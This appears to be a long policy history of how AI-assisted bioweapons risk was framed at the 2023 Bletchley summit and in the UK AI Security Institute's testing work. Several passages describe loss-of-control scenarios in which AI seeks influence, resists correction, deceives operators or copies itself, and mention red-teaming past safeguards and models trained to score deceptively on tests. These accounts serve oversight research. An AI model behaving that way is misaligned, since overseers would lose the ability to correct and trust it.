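Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked the report on 2 November, the second day of the summit. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, he accepted that a language model might save "a bit of time" over a search engine, but asked whether the user would know how to do the hard laboratory work. Meta released open models, so LeCun had an interest in the debate, but he had identified the two things the interim report had not measured. He had no data either, so his "bit of time" was a guess, just as Anthropic's "likely small" was a judgement.

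### Alarm ahead of the data, or reasonable caution?

Sceptics thought that, without a baseline, the data did not justify the alarm. Almost everything in the MIT exercise and the published accounts of red teaming is equally consistent with chatbots being dangerous and with their merely repeating information that people could easily find elsewhere, so it should not change anyone's mind about which is true.

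Comparing people using AI with people using only the internet would not have taken years. Fourteen weeks before the summit, Anthropic called for such a comparison, and RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), included an internet-only group. In *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum said it seemed important to publicise RAND's negative result, partly because they had previously shared claims of AI uplift.

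Sceptics also argue that acting on weak evidence can do harm. Von Csefalvay warned in 2022 that frightening headlines about AI and chemical weapons could lead to rules that impeded research without making anyone safer. The same could happen in biology, where restrictions on models or training data would mostly affect people doing legitimate work.

Those who favoured caution thought it imprudent to wait for controlled data. The warnings of 2023 were mostly about future models, so a trial of existing ones could not have refuted them. Even if chatbots had provided no uplift in October 2023, Amodei's forecast for 2025 and 2026 might still have come true. Governments also need time to recruit specialists and build secure tests, so one that started only after a trial had found a large effect might already be too late.

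A quick trial might also have been falsely reassuring, because a small trial can easily miss a gain of a few percentage points. Later controlled studies have had mixed results, even within a single company. For example, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports some uplift for novices but critical mistakes in their best plan.

After the summit, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and RAND argued for caution. In RAND's *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, they described AI-assisted biology as promising but unpredictable, and urged governments to decide faster which risks deserved most attention and what adequate tests would involve. Their proposal is much less restrictive than a ban, and it would produce some of the evidence that sceptics found missing.

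How much evidence a government needs depends on what it wants to do. The 2023 studies were enough to justify funding better tests and asking companies for access to their models, because these steps were fairly cheap and easy to reverse. The studies were a poor basis for removing a whole field of research from training data, and they did not justify telling the public that chatbots had already made biological attacks easier. Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and asked them to fund it.

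## What did the summit papers and the declaration claim?

British officials made more cautious claims about biological risk in the papers they published before the summit than Prime Minister Rishi Sunak did when he presented them. The officials wrote that AI had so far had a limited effect on biological risk, and that studies had not yet properly compared chatbots with web search. Sunak put chemical and biological weapons first among the dangers he listed. Six days later, the governments at Bletchley agreed on wording that mentioned "biotechnology" but not weapons.

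### The draft of the joint statement

Britain circulated a draft of the joint statement before it published any of the technical papers. The draft was dated 16 October, and Milligan and Deutsch had seen a copy by the 19th. It expressed concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and claimed that the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models had the potential for "significant, even catastrophic, harm". None of the passages they quoted includes a probability.

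Officials wanted to settle the declaration's wording by 25 October, the day Britain published the discussion paper. Unless Britain shared early copies, the other governments had to negotiate the summit's conclusions before they could read the evidence for them.

### Biology in the discussion paper

The UK government offered the discussion paper as background reading and said it represented neither government policy nor the views of the eight outside experts who had commented on it. The experts worked mainly on AI and its safety, and none was known as a specialist in biological weapons.

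The passage on biology runs to about 400 words and also covers chemical weapons. Officials wrote that existing models could give tailored scientific explanations and laboratory instructions, had some ability to plan and troubleshoot experiments, and could direct laboratory robots. They expected future models to know more, reason better and make more complex plans. They also discussed biological design tools, which fell outside the paper's definition of frontier AI, and wrote that a chatbot could make these tools easier to use and might one day have similar abilities itself.

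The summit papers qualified this account heavily. They said that experts disagreed about how much risk AI would add, that the effect of existing systems was "still limited", and that significant barriers remained for anyone attempting new laboratory work. It was also unclear whether frontier models added anything to existing tools such as web search, because "studies do not yet control for this".

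Without that comparison, "limited" could mean a small effect or none. Officials gave no source for the word, so it was presumably their own judgement. They also put the remark about web search, the most important sentence in the passage, under the heading "Projected capabilities", although it concerns studies of existing models. A reader who only wanted to know what AI could do in 2023 might have missed it.

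The sources were thin. The passage has 16 footnotes, numbered 193 to 208, and six of them cite the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report on AI and the life sciences, which NTI had not yet published. In five of the six it is the only source. Officials relied on it for these statements:

- Experts disagree about the size of the risk.
- Models can provide tailored knowledge and laboratory instructions.
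- Models have some ability to design experiments and correct faults in them.
- Future systems may make instructions easier to follow and laboratories more automated.
- Significant barriers remain for new laboratory work.

The list includes both reassuring and worrying claims, so officials do not seem to have used the report only to warn of danger. But the public could not check any of the claims until NTI released the report in the week of the summit, and even then the evidence was mostly interviews with specialists.

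Three of the other ten footnotes cite ChemCrow, the system that connected a language model to chemistry tools. One cites the MIT classroom exercise, which is the only source for a sentence that begins "Studies have shown". The rest cite the other chemistry project from April 2023, define terms or refer to work on biological design tools. None cites the red teaming that Anthropic had described in July or the interim report that RAND published in October. RAND was a partner of the Taskforce, but its report probably came out too late to be cited.

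Officials made a stronger claim just before the passage on biology, in the introduction to misuse. They wrote that AI might help people carry out cyber attacks, run disinformation campaigns and design biological or chemical weapons, and then that it would "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. In Annex B, to which the footnote refers, the second statement is about attackers in general, though a reader could easily take it to mean that AI was almost certain to make biological weapons easier to build. Officials claimed nothing so strong in the passage on biology.

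### Loss of control in the discussion paper

The discussion paper gives loss of control more than twice as much space as biology. Officials described two ways it could happen, which could reinforce each other. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI was cheaper or more effective, until it became too difficult to take them back. Or an AI system might act to gain influence, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome human countermeasures.

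The summit papers described early signs of abilities including manipulation and hacking. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one side, and they were considerably more likely to agree with that side afterwards. But the UK government judged that these abilities did not yet pose a significant risk, and called a catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

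Officials noted that loss of control could also begin with misuse, if a terrorist deliberately gave an AI system a goal, such as preserving itself, that led it to resist human control. The summit's division of risks into misuse and loss of control did not allow for a case that was both.

### Annex B and its scale of probability

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* gives the clearest judgements about likelihood. (Generative AI means systems that create new text, images or other content.) The report drew on intelligence assessments, published research and expert advice. It ranked digital dangers, such as cyber attacks, fraud, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse, as the most likely and most harmful up to 2025. It predicted that risks to political systems would become equally significant as AI spread.

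Annex B ends with a "probability yardstick", which assigns a numerical range to each phrase for probability, such as "likely". Without one, some readers would take "likely" to mean 60% and others 90%. The ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst has to choose one phrase or the other. The table shows the scale with an example of each phrase the analysts used.

| Phrase | Probability | Example, for the period to 2025 |
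|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Physical supply chains remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals take up generative AI as fast as everyone else |
| Likely | 55–75% | Physical security risks rise as AI enters infrastructure |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | AI speeds up some related technologies, such as biotechnology |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | AI fully automates computer hacking |
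| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open models overtake the leading commercial ones |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |

The first example matters most for biology. The analysts thought AI might help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment, attack planning and weapons development, but were almost certain that dependence on physical supply chains would remain "an impediment" to using AI for sophisticated physical attacks. Their confidence that this obstacle would still exist doesn't show how effective it would be at stopping attackers.

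Annex B listed "Weapon instruction" among its most significant risks. It said violent groups could use AI to assemble knowledge for physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. Leading companies were building safeguards, but these varied in effectiveness. Attackers would still have to obtain components and equipment and acquire tacit knowledge. But those barriers had been falling, and AI "could accelerate this trend".

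None of these sentences about weapons uses a phrase from the yardstick, so the published assessment contains no probability that AI would help someone make a biological weapon. The analysts gave a probability range for whether AI would automate hacking, but for biological weapons they wrote only "can" and "could". They may have lacked enough evidence for a number, or they may have left a secret estimate out of the public version.

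The main analysis in Annex B covers only about 18 months. Amodei's forecast to the US Senate was for a later period, between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so the two are compatible. The UK government expected that any extra risk from combining AI with biotechnology would probably come after 2025. Annex B also excludes military uses of AI, so the ranking does not cover secret weapons programmes run by states.

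### Five pictures of 2030 in Annex A

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* covers the longer term. For this paper, the Government Office for Science drew on more than 50 experts and research from April to September 2023. The office's staff thought exact forecasts of AI were unreliable, so they wrote five scenarios for 2030. Each combines different assumptions about how capable AI will be, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.

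| Scenario | Main development by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers build highly autonomous agents |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Narrow systems replace workers in some industries |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems lead to widespread crime |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company claims to have built human-level AI |
| AI disappoints | Progress slows and investors lose interest |

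Bioweapons appear only in half a sentence of the scenario "Unpredictable advanced AI". In it, developers outside the large companies combine several AI systems with other software and release the result with few safeguards. Attacks on infrastructure become more frequent and severe, and in 2030 the intelligence services begin to notice terrorist groups "trying to develop bioweapons using these tools". The scenario does not cover whether they succeed.

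The office presented the five scenarios as plausible stories, not predictions, and gave them no probabilities, so an event that appears in one of the five does not necessarily have a 20% chance of happening. It also warned that something described in one scenario might happen to a lesser extent in the others. It left out new government action and any story in which things mostly go well, because it wanted policymakers to use the scenarios to test possible responses. As a result, all five are gloomier than a fair sample of possible futures would be.

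In the bioweapons scenario, terrorists use open-source tools that large companies did not build. The summit's agreement with a few frontier companies to test their models before release would not have covered these tools. One policy problem the scenario raises is how to hold the developers of such tools to account across borders.

The office found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from losing control of future AI, but many experts considered one highly unlikely. It described three routes to catastrophe, none of which was an engineered pandemic: an AI system that pursues harmful goals and resists correction, a single company's faulty model that comes to underlie many vital systems, and a society that depends irreversibly on systems it does not understand. The office also thought it would be inefficient to concentrate on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear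 near-term ones.

### The speech of 26 October

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) presented these papers at the Royal Society. He said he had taken the "highly unusual step" of publishing the government's analysis, including an assessment by the intelligence community (probably Annex B). He said the reports gave "a stark warning" that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons if the world mishandled the technology.

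The carefully worded sentence describes what could happen if governments failed to act, not what chatbots could already do. But he did not mention that his officials considered the current effect limited, that they did not know whether AI was more useful than a search engine, or that they were almost certain physical supply chains would remain an obstacle.

He was much more careful about loss of control. He called it the most unlikely case, said some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He gave that reassurance directly after his remarks about human extinction, so it did not clearly apply to weapons, but Computer Weekly applied it to AI risks in general. A listener could reasonably have concluded that loss of control was remote and disputed, while AI help with biological weapons was an established danger.

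Sunak refused to "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models, and argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

News organisations emphasised different parts of the speech. The Reuters report *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (Sandle, 2023) named chemical or biological weapons first among the dangers. So did *Rishi Sunak says AI has threats and risks* (2023), a BBC report carried by FBC News, though it added that the potential for harm was disputed. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) put extinction in its headline. None of the three led with fraud or hacking, the risks the government's analysts had ranked highest.

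### From the draft to the Bletchley Declaration

The governments softened the joint statement before agreeing it on 1 November. The word "dangerous" appears four times in the draft passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted, but never in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). "The most dangerous capabilities" became "the most significant capabilities", and "potentially dangerous" became "potentially harmful". The final text kept "catastrophic", in the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

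The language on control weakened most between the draft and the final declaration. In the draft, AI systems might "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which could describe anything from a superintelligence that resists human control to a program that misreads its instructions. The final text also no longer presents misuse and control as the most significant risks at the frontier, stating only that substantial risks "may arise" from them.

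The wording on biology seems to have changed less, judging by a newspaper's paraphrase of the draft. In the declaration, the governments said they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and also concerned that frontier AI might amplify risks such as disinformation. In its press release on the declaration, the UK government listed all three together as the causes of particular concern.

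In the declaration, "such risks" means both misuse and unintended problems of control, so it covers an accident in an automated laboratory as well as a terrorist attack. The declaration does not contain the words "weapon" or "terrorist", and biotechnology is a large and mostly peaceful industry, so a government could sign without accepting that chatbots might help people make biological weapons. This vagueness probably made the text easier to agree on, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of what each government believed about the threat.

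In the declaration, the governments planned to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop their own policies in response, which might include safety testing and more transparency from companies. They made no promises specific to biology, and they allowed for different approaches in different countries. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the declaration, and New Zealand added its support in October 2024.

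### The demonstrations and the roundtables

Two days before the summit, Hogarth (2023) announced that the Taskforce would also present its research to delegates on the first day. He had tripled the capacity of his research team and now had 11 partner organisations, whose fields included biosecurity. In September he had named no partner devoted to biosecurity, so the Taskforce seems to have acquired much of its outside expertise in biology after ministers had chosen biology as their example.

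The government's summary of Hogarth's announcement does not specify what the team would show on biology, and its notes on the roundtables do not describe the demonstrations. These records therefore do not establish whether delegates saw a comparison with web search or only a chatbot answering difficult questions.

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse. According to the UK government, the latest systems, "GPT4 and equivalents", made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to act, for example by carrying out cyber attacks or designing biological or chemical weapons. Participants expected the danger to grow as models became more accurate and more widely available. They thought companies' safeguards needed government support, and wanted companies and governments to work together urgently, especially on testing.

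"Slightly easier" is a firmer claim than anything in the discussion paper's passage on biology. A week earlier, officials had written that nobody knew whether models added anything to web search. The government's summary stated as fact that models helped, without giving a source or saying what the comparison was. Participants may have meant easier than with no tools at all, which is almost trivial, or easier than with a search engine, which would have required evidence that no one had published.

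The participants may have based this claim on unpublished results, perhaps seen in the demonstrations. Or somebody condensing a long conversation into a few points could have extended a reasonable statement about hacking to biology by accident. The sentence combines cyber attacks with weapons, and the discussion paper had already reported a limited uplift on cyber attacks. Britain published the points after discussing them with the chairs, and did not record who had said what or whether anyone disagreed.

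Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control, where participants were less worried about current AI systems. They said these systems were relatively easy to control because they needed human instructions, usually failed at long-term plans and could do little in the physical world. The participants concluded that current systems posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build one that would substantially escape human oversight.

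The loss-of-control group suggested that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier development. The misuse group asked mainly for research, testing and safeguards, even though it had concluded that the danger of misuse already existed in a small way. Perhaps the loss-of-control group went further because it thought that a loss of control could not be reversed, while a society could recover from most attacks. The summary also notes that a pause would work only if governments could stop bad actors from ignoring it.

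One sentence in that summary is almost identical to one in Annex A. According to both, there is insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI if it is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". The participants may have adopted the government's wording after discussing it, or an official may have inserted it when writing up the session, so the roundtable is not independent confirmation of Annex A's earlier claim.

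Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the roundtable for scientists. The government summarised the participants' view as "Epistemic modesty is crucial", meaning that people should avoid claiming more than they know. The participants also thought that AI companies should have to prove their models were safe, and that scientists should design the tests.

### The chair's statement

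At the end of the summit, the UK government reported that participants had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". They had not agreed on which risks should come first. Many wanted governments to tackle current and future harms at the same time.

Participants also discussed more ambitious policies for later meetings, including making voluntary commitments legally binding, testing models during training, and requiring developers to prove some models safe before release. The only specific misuse on that list is election interference. Biological weapons were part of the case for holding the summit, but the list has no proposal specific to them, such as better screening of DNA orders or rules for biological design tools.

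The summit's practical result on safety was an agreement among some of the countries and companies that governments would help test the next generation of models. The tests could cover biological risks without the agreement having to name them. Testing also suited the evidence better than a new restriction would have, because officials had just admitted that they did not know how much the models helped people make biological weapons.

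### An international scientific report

The summit also commissioned a review of the evidence. Britain had circulated the idea by mid-October, when Milligan and Deutsch described an annual "state of the science" report that would summarise existing research. In his speech, Sunak compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. He proposed that the countries and organisations at the summit nominate a panel of experts to write it.

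The plan had changed slightly by 2 November. The science department commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a group of AI academics who would write the text, while the countries' representatives would sit on a separate panel that advised them. Bengio was eminent, but he already sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and had commented on the discussion paper, so he was not a complete outsider.

In a written statement after the summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that the report would "collate and distil" the latest knowledge from around the world. It could therefore summarise existing research on AI and biology for governments, but not supply the missing comparison with web search. The first edition came out before the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

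### Did the headline match the papers?

The table sets out what each document claimed about biology, and how certain its writers were.

| Date in 2023 | Document | Claim about biology | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Draft seen by Milligan and Deutsch | Particular concern about biotechnology | No probability quoted |
| 25 October | Discussion paper | Present effect limited but may grow | Experts disagree, and gain over web search unclear |
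| Late October | Annex A | Terrorists try to make bioweapons in one of five scenarios | Plausible, not a prediction |
| Late October | Annex B | AI can help attackers assemble knowledge | No probability, but supply chains almost certain to remain an obstacle |
| 26 October | Sunak's speech | AI could make weapons easier to build | "Could", with no mention of doubts |
| 1 November | Misuse roundtable | GPT-4 and similar models make attacks slightly easier | Stated as fact |
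| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | Special concern about biotechnology | "Potential for" catastrophic harm from frontier AI |

The headline matched the three technical papers as a claim about what was possible. All three said AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and Sunak said only that it could.

The order of his list did not match the papers, none of which ranked biology first over any period. Annex B ranked digital risks above physical ones in both likelihood and harm, and the other two papers did not rank the dangers. His defenders could point out that the summit was about future models, and that even a small chance of a pandemic may deserve more attention than a great deal of fraud. This argument is reasonable, but it was not in the analysis he was presenting.

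Sunak also argued that when so many of the largest developers warned of these risks, leaders had a duty to take them seriously. But in Annex A, his own government had cautioned that companies needed investors and users to believe in the power of their models, and that this was highly likely to influence what their leaders said in public and in private. This caution was about claims that human-level AI was near, but it is also relevant to warnings about weapons, because saying that a model could help to build them promotes it as powerful.

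Sunak published the papers, which included doubts he had not mentioned. In them, the government said that AI might one day help terrorists make biological weapons, but that it was more worried about hackers and fraudsters over the next 18 months.

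## How did the framing pass into the AI Security Institute?

The institute Sunak announced in his October speech started with a long list of things to test, including biology. Three months later it had narrowed its work on misuse to two subjects, one of them chemical and biological capabilities. Biology kept that position after the government changed in July 2024 and the institute was renamed in February 2025.

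### From Taskforce to institute

The Frontier AI Taskforce illustrated its work with the same two dangers, cyber attacks and biology, in both progress reports it published before the summit. In September it wrote about AI that got better at "modelling biology". By 30 October it had changed this to "advancing biology", which could describe a chatbot that helps with research as well as a biological design tool. By then the Taskforce had also partnered with Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy that specialised in biosecurity.

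On 2 November, Donelan wrote to a House of Lords committee about the Taskforce's move to a more permanent structure (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). Her department, DSIT, published the new body's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the same day. According to the paper, the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

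Biology has a modest place in the founding paper. The department's introductory examples of misuse were disinformation, cyber attacks and chemical weapons. It left out biological weapons, although Sunak had mentioned the two kinds together a week earlier. Biology does appear in the first of four areas that early tests would probably cover:

1. "dual-use" abilities that might help an attacker, with cyber crime, biological or chemical science, persuasion, disinformation and the acquisition of weapons as examples
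2. effects on society, including bias, privacy and trust in institutions
3. the security of AI systems and the strength of their safeguards
4. loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

This list includes both of the summit's main dangers, but also bias and misinformation, which the summit's scope document had left mostly to other bodies. The institute therefore began with a wider remit than the summit.

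The institute's job was also narrower than the Taskforce's. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that two of the Taskforce's functions stayed in the department: finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. The second had been the main reason for creating the Taskforce. The institute was left with the research on risk.

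Most of the Taskforce's people stayed. Its researchers became the core of the institute, Hogarth remained chair, and the advisory board kept its role, with its three security officials. DSIT promised to fund the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

The institute received no legal powers over companies. It would not decide whether a company could release a model, and it would not certify any model as safe.

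### Two kinds of misuse

In February 2024 Hogarth announced that the institute's work on misuse would concentrate on two "workstreams": chemical and biological capabilities, and offensive cyber capabilities. He said both posed risks of large-scale harm "if left unchecked". Four days later the AI Safety Institute explained that it had chosen risks that were significant and plausible, and subjects on which it had its own experts or could find a partner.

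Biology had become more prominent mainly because other kinds of misuse dropped off the list. The choice also differed from the ranking in Annex B, where analysts had put digital dangers such as fraud and cyber attacks first. The list kept cyber attacks but dropped fraud, and it also kept biological weapons, for which the analysts had published no probability.

The institute was evidently giving more weight to the worst possible harms than to the most likely ones. This suits a body whose mission is to prevent surprise, since likely harms such as more online fraud are already expected. But the decision to create a biology workstream is not evidence that officials had found a large uplift.

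Labour won the general election in July 2024, and Peter Kyle took over the science department. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published that October, listed the same two kinds of misuse. The main addition was that the team studying effects on society now also considered how AI might enable crime and destabilise society.

### A new name

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would also gain a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office. The announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

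The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government as saying that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In his statement in the UK Parliament record, Kyle's first example of these serious risks was the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, followed by cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) repeated the list in the same order ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee.

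Kyle told MPs that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Raywood reported that Hogarth likewise said the team's focus "from the start has been on security". This is true of biology and cyber attacks but not of bias, which was among the founding priorities. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the original aim was to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

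In February 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described its own experiment on bias, in which researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to suggest careers for them. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were described as affluent and 13% of the time if they were described as less affluent. Kyle said other parts of his department would deal with bias, through a competition for technical solutions and its work on checking AI products.

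The institute kept some of its research on society and has since published studies of how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters and why they flatter users.

Critics disagreed about what the new name meant. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) treated it as a significant change in Britain's approach to safety. The AI Now Institute, a research group that had attended the summit, saw a turn towards the armed forces. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that frontier models have weaknesses that make them risky in national security work. This argument against military use of AI does not address whether the state should test what a chatbot can tell a terrorist.

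### Why biology survived

In October 2024 AISI said it chose subjects where the potential harm was greatest, where the state had special expertise, and where others were not already doing the work. Biology fit all three criteria well, since a pandemic could kill millions and, as Clifford had told MPs, the state knew things about such threats that companies did not.

Bias did worse on the second and third. In the founding paper, the department had named five British organisations and research programmes whose work on AI's effects on society the institute could build on, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It named none for biological or chemical misuse.

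Politics probably helped too. Politicians argue about what counts as bias and what people should be free to say, but nearly all of them want to keep biological weapons from terrorists. Most of the companies whose models the institute tests are American, and it relies on their cooperation. A remit focused on weapons and crime was easier to defend in both Washington and Westminster than one that included the politics of chatbots' answers. This is an inference from the circumstances, since Kyle presented the new name as describing work already under way.

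By the election, the institute also had a biology team, partners and a large private collection of test questions. A new minister who dropped the subject would have had to abandon all of them. None of these reasons for continuing the work depends on how likely an attack is, so the institute would probably have continued it whether the early tests were alarming or reassuring.

### Biology at Seoul, Paris and Delhi

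The summits that followed Bletchley were less consistent. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. The Bletchley agenda had consisted of the same two concerns, but the Bletchley Declaration had not named the weapons.

AI companies promised at Seoul to define the thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. Governments agreed to help, and AISI wrote that 27 countries and the EU had recognised their role in this. AISI began to identify its own "capability thresholds", specific abilities that it could test for and that should trigger protective measures, such as an ability that removes an obstacle now facing attackers. For each threshold, the institute wanted to decide in advance which test results would count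 as crossing it, so that nobody could change the criteria after seeing a model's score.

The Paris meeting in February 2025 had a much broader agenda, and Britain and the United States refused to sign its agreement, as Say noted in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The British government said, among other objections, that the text did not deal adequately with national security. Kyle announced the institute's new name the same week. Delhi hosted the next meeting, the "AI Impact Summit", in February 2026. Unlike Britain in September 2023, neither host publicly gave biological attack as a reason for its meeting.

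Government testing bodies continued their technical cooperation separately and now meet as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network discussed testing methods before the Delhi summit and again in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI. Its name, like the British institute's, does not include the word "safety".

### How the institute tests for biological misuse

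The institute starts testing with a step it calls risk modelling, in which staff work out how a particular kind of attacker might cause harm and where in the process a model could help. If the attacker is a beginner, the test questions should sound like a beginner's, so the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and a model. An expert's questions would make the model seem more useful to a beginner than it is, because they already contain knowledge that a beginner lacks.

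The cheapest tests are sets of written questions. The early team had used 101 questions on microbiology. By May 2024, AISI had more than 600 private, expert-written questions on chemistry and biology (AISI, 2024). The current sets cover general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory techniques. Models write their answers, and a second model marks them against an expert's marking scheme. Human experts also mark some answers to check that the automatic marks are reasonable.

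The institute also gives the questions to people with doctorates, whose scores serve as a baseline. AISI reports that they score less than half marks on average, presumably because nobody has specialised in the whole of biology or chemistry. A model that beats this average may still score lower than a specialist does in their own subject.

Longer written tasks, such as the planning exercise that Pencharz and colleagues described, test whether a model can combine many steps. In red teaming, experts either work through the defined steps of a scenario or start with a broad goal and see how far they can get with the model's help.

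The most informative and expensive tests are uplift trials, in which volunteers attempt a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one. The institute has run such trials, which were missing in 2023, and has extended them to laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute compared how well non-experts wrote experimental plans with AI and with the internet alone, and used a real laboratory in assessing whether the plans were feasible. In other studies, novices attempted difficult laboratory work with a model's help.

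Trials take too long to repeat for every new model. AISI therefore uses them to learn what level of ability should cause concern, and then watches for that level with cheaper tests. In 2024 it was trying out a system of three tiers:

| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests on many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
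| Standard | Work harder to draw out the model's abilities, with some expert questioning | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Carry out full expert questioning, sometimes with a trial on people | Several weeks |

A worrying result at one tier leads to testing at the next, so a false negative at the first tier could end the process before anybody looks more closely. The institute acknowledged this problem and said it was an open scientific question how well the cheap tests predict the results of the expensive ones.

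Other staff test safeguards. A model may contain dangerous information that its safeguards keep from users, so the institute has to measure both what the model contains and how reliably the safeguards withhold it. The institute's "red team" tries to get past the safeguards as an attacker would, then tells the company which methods worked. The company tries to fix the fault and reports back, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article.

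All of this depends on companies giving access voluntarily. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. This shows how much some companies trust the institute, but Anthropic chose who received access and could have excluded it.

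The institute works closely with British intelligence agencies to prepare for new threats, and some of its staff came from them. The agencies can tell the institute which parts of an attack are hardest, and therefore where help from a model would matter most.

### The gap around biological design tools

The founding paper allowed the institute to study specialised systems with a high potential for harm, which would include some biological design tools. In practice, the institute concentrated on general-purpose models. It chose them partly by how much computing power developers had used to train them, and admitted that this method could miss other dangerous systems. A biological design tool can need far less computing power than a chatbot, so the method would be likely to miss it.

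The regular risk reviews that Smith and colleagues had proposed for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in place of evaluations, would help cover this gap. There are many design tools, often built by small academic groups, and most cannot produce the written answers that a chatbot test requires. A periodic review is cheaper and could cover the whole field. However, it relies on published research, so it might be slow to detect a sudden advance.

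The government has responded through the institute's research. On 26 October 2026 AISI published two studies of biological models. In one, it found that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly released protein models made them safer, but that this might not last if somebody trained the models further. In the other, it tested whether AI coding agents, which write and run software on their own, could rebuild published biological tools from limited information.

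The second study concerns a problem that the Centre's proposal was not designed for. Developers can protect a design tool by giving it only to approved users, but this achieves little if a coding agent can recreate the tool from a scientific paper. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that such agents could help people build or modify harmful tools and so get around safeguards. If they are right, a frontier model could give an attacker a design tool as well as advice, and the institute would have to test for both.

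The two studies provide some of the research on technical safeguards that Smith and colleagues had also requested, but not the regular review of the whole field.

### Secrecy and outside checking

In the founding paper, DSIT complained that AI companies ran most tests of advanced models themselves, and that nobody else, including governments, could verify the results. The institute partly solved this problem for the government but created a similar one for everybody else, who cannot see its biological questions, repeat its tests or check how its staff marked the answers. The blogger 1a3orn had raised the same objection to secret evidence in 2023. Hogarth reported that even Yann LeCun, who had attacked RAND's interim report, welcomed the institute in the hope that it would supply "hard data". The institute's data only partly meets that hope, because outsiders cannot examine it.

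The AI Safety Institute says it keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and it withholds results that are commercially sensitive or affect national security. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and the score would mean little. Publishing details of the biology tests might also help an attacker.

This is a good reason to hide the questions, but a weaker one for hiding how many people took part in a trial, how the researchers chose them or how uncertain the result was, since those details would not help anyone build a weapon.

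The institute has made some of its work public. In April 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and it later added dozens of ready-made tests. Pencharz and colleagues demonstrated their method on a harmless task so they could publish it. These steps help other researchers run their own tests, but not check the institute's findings on dangerous biology.

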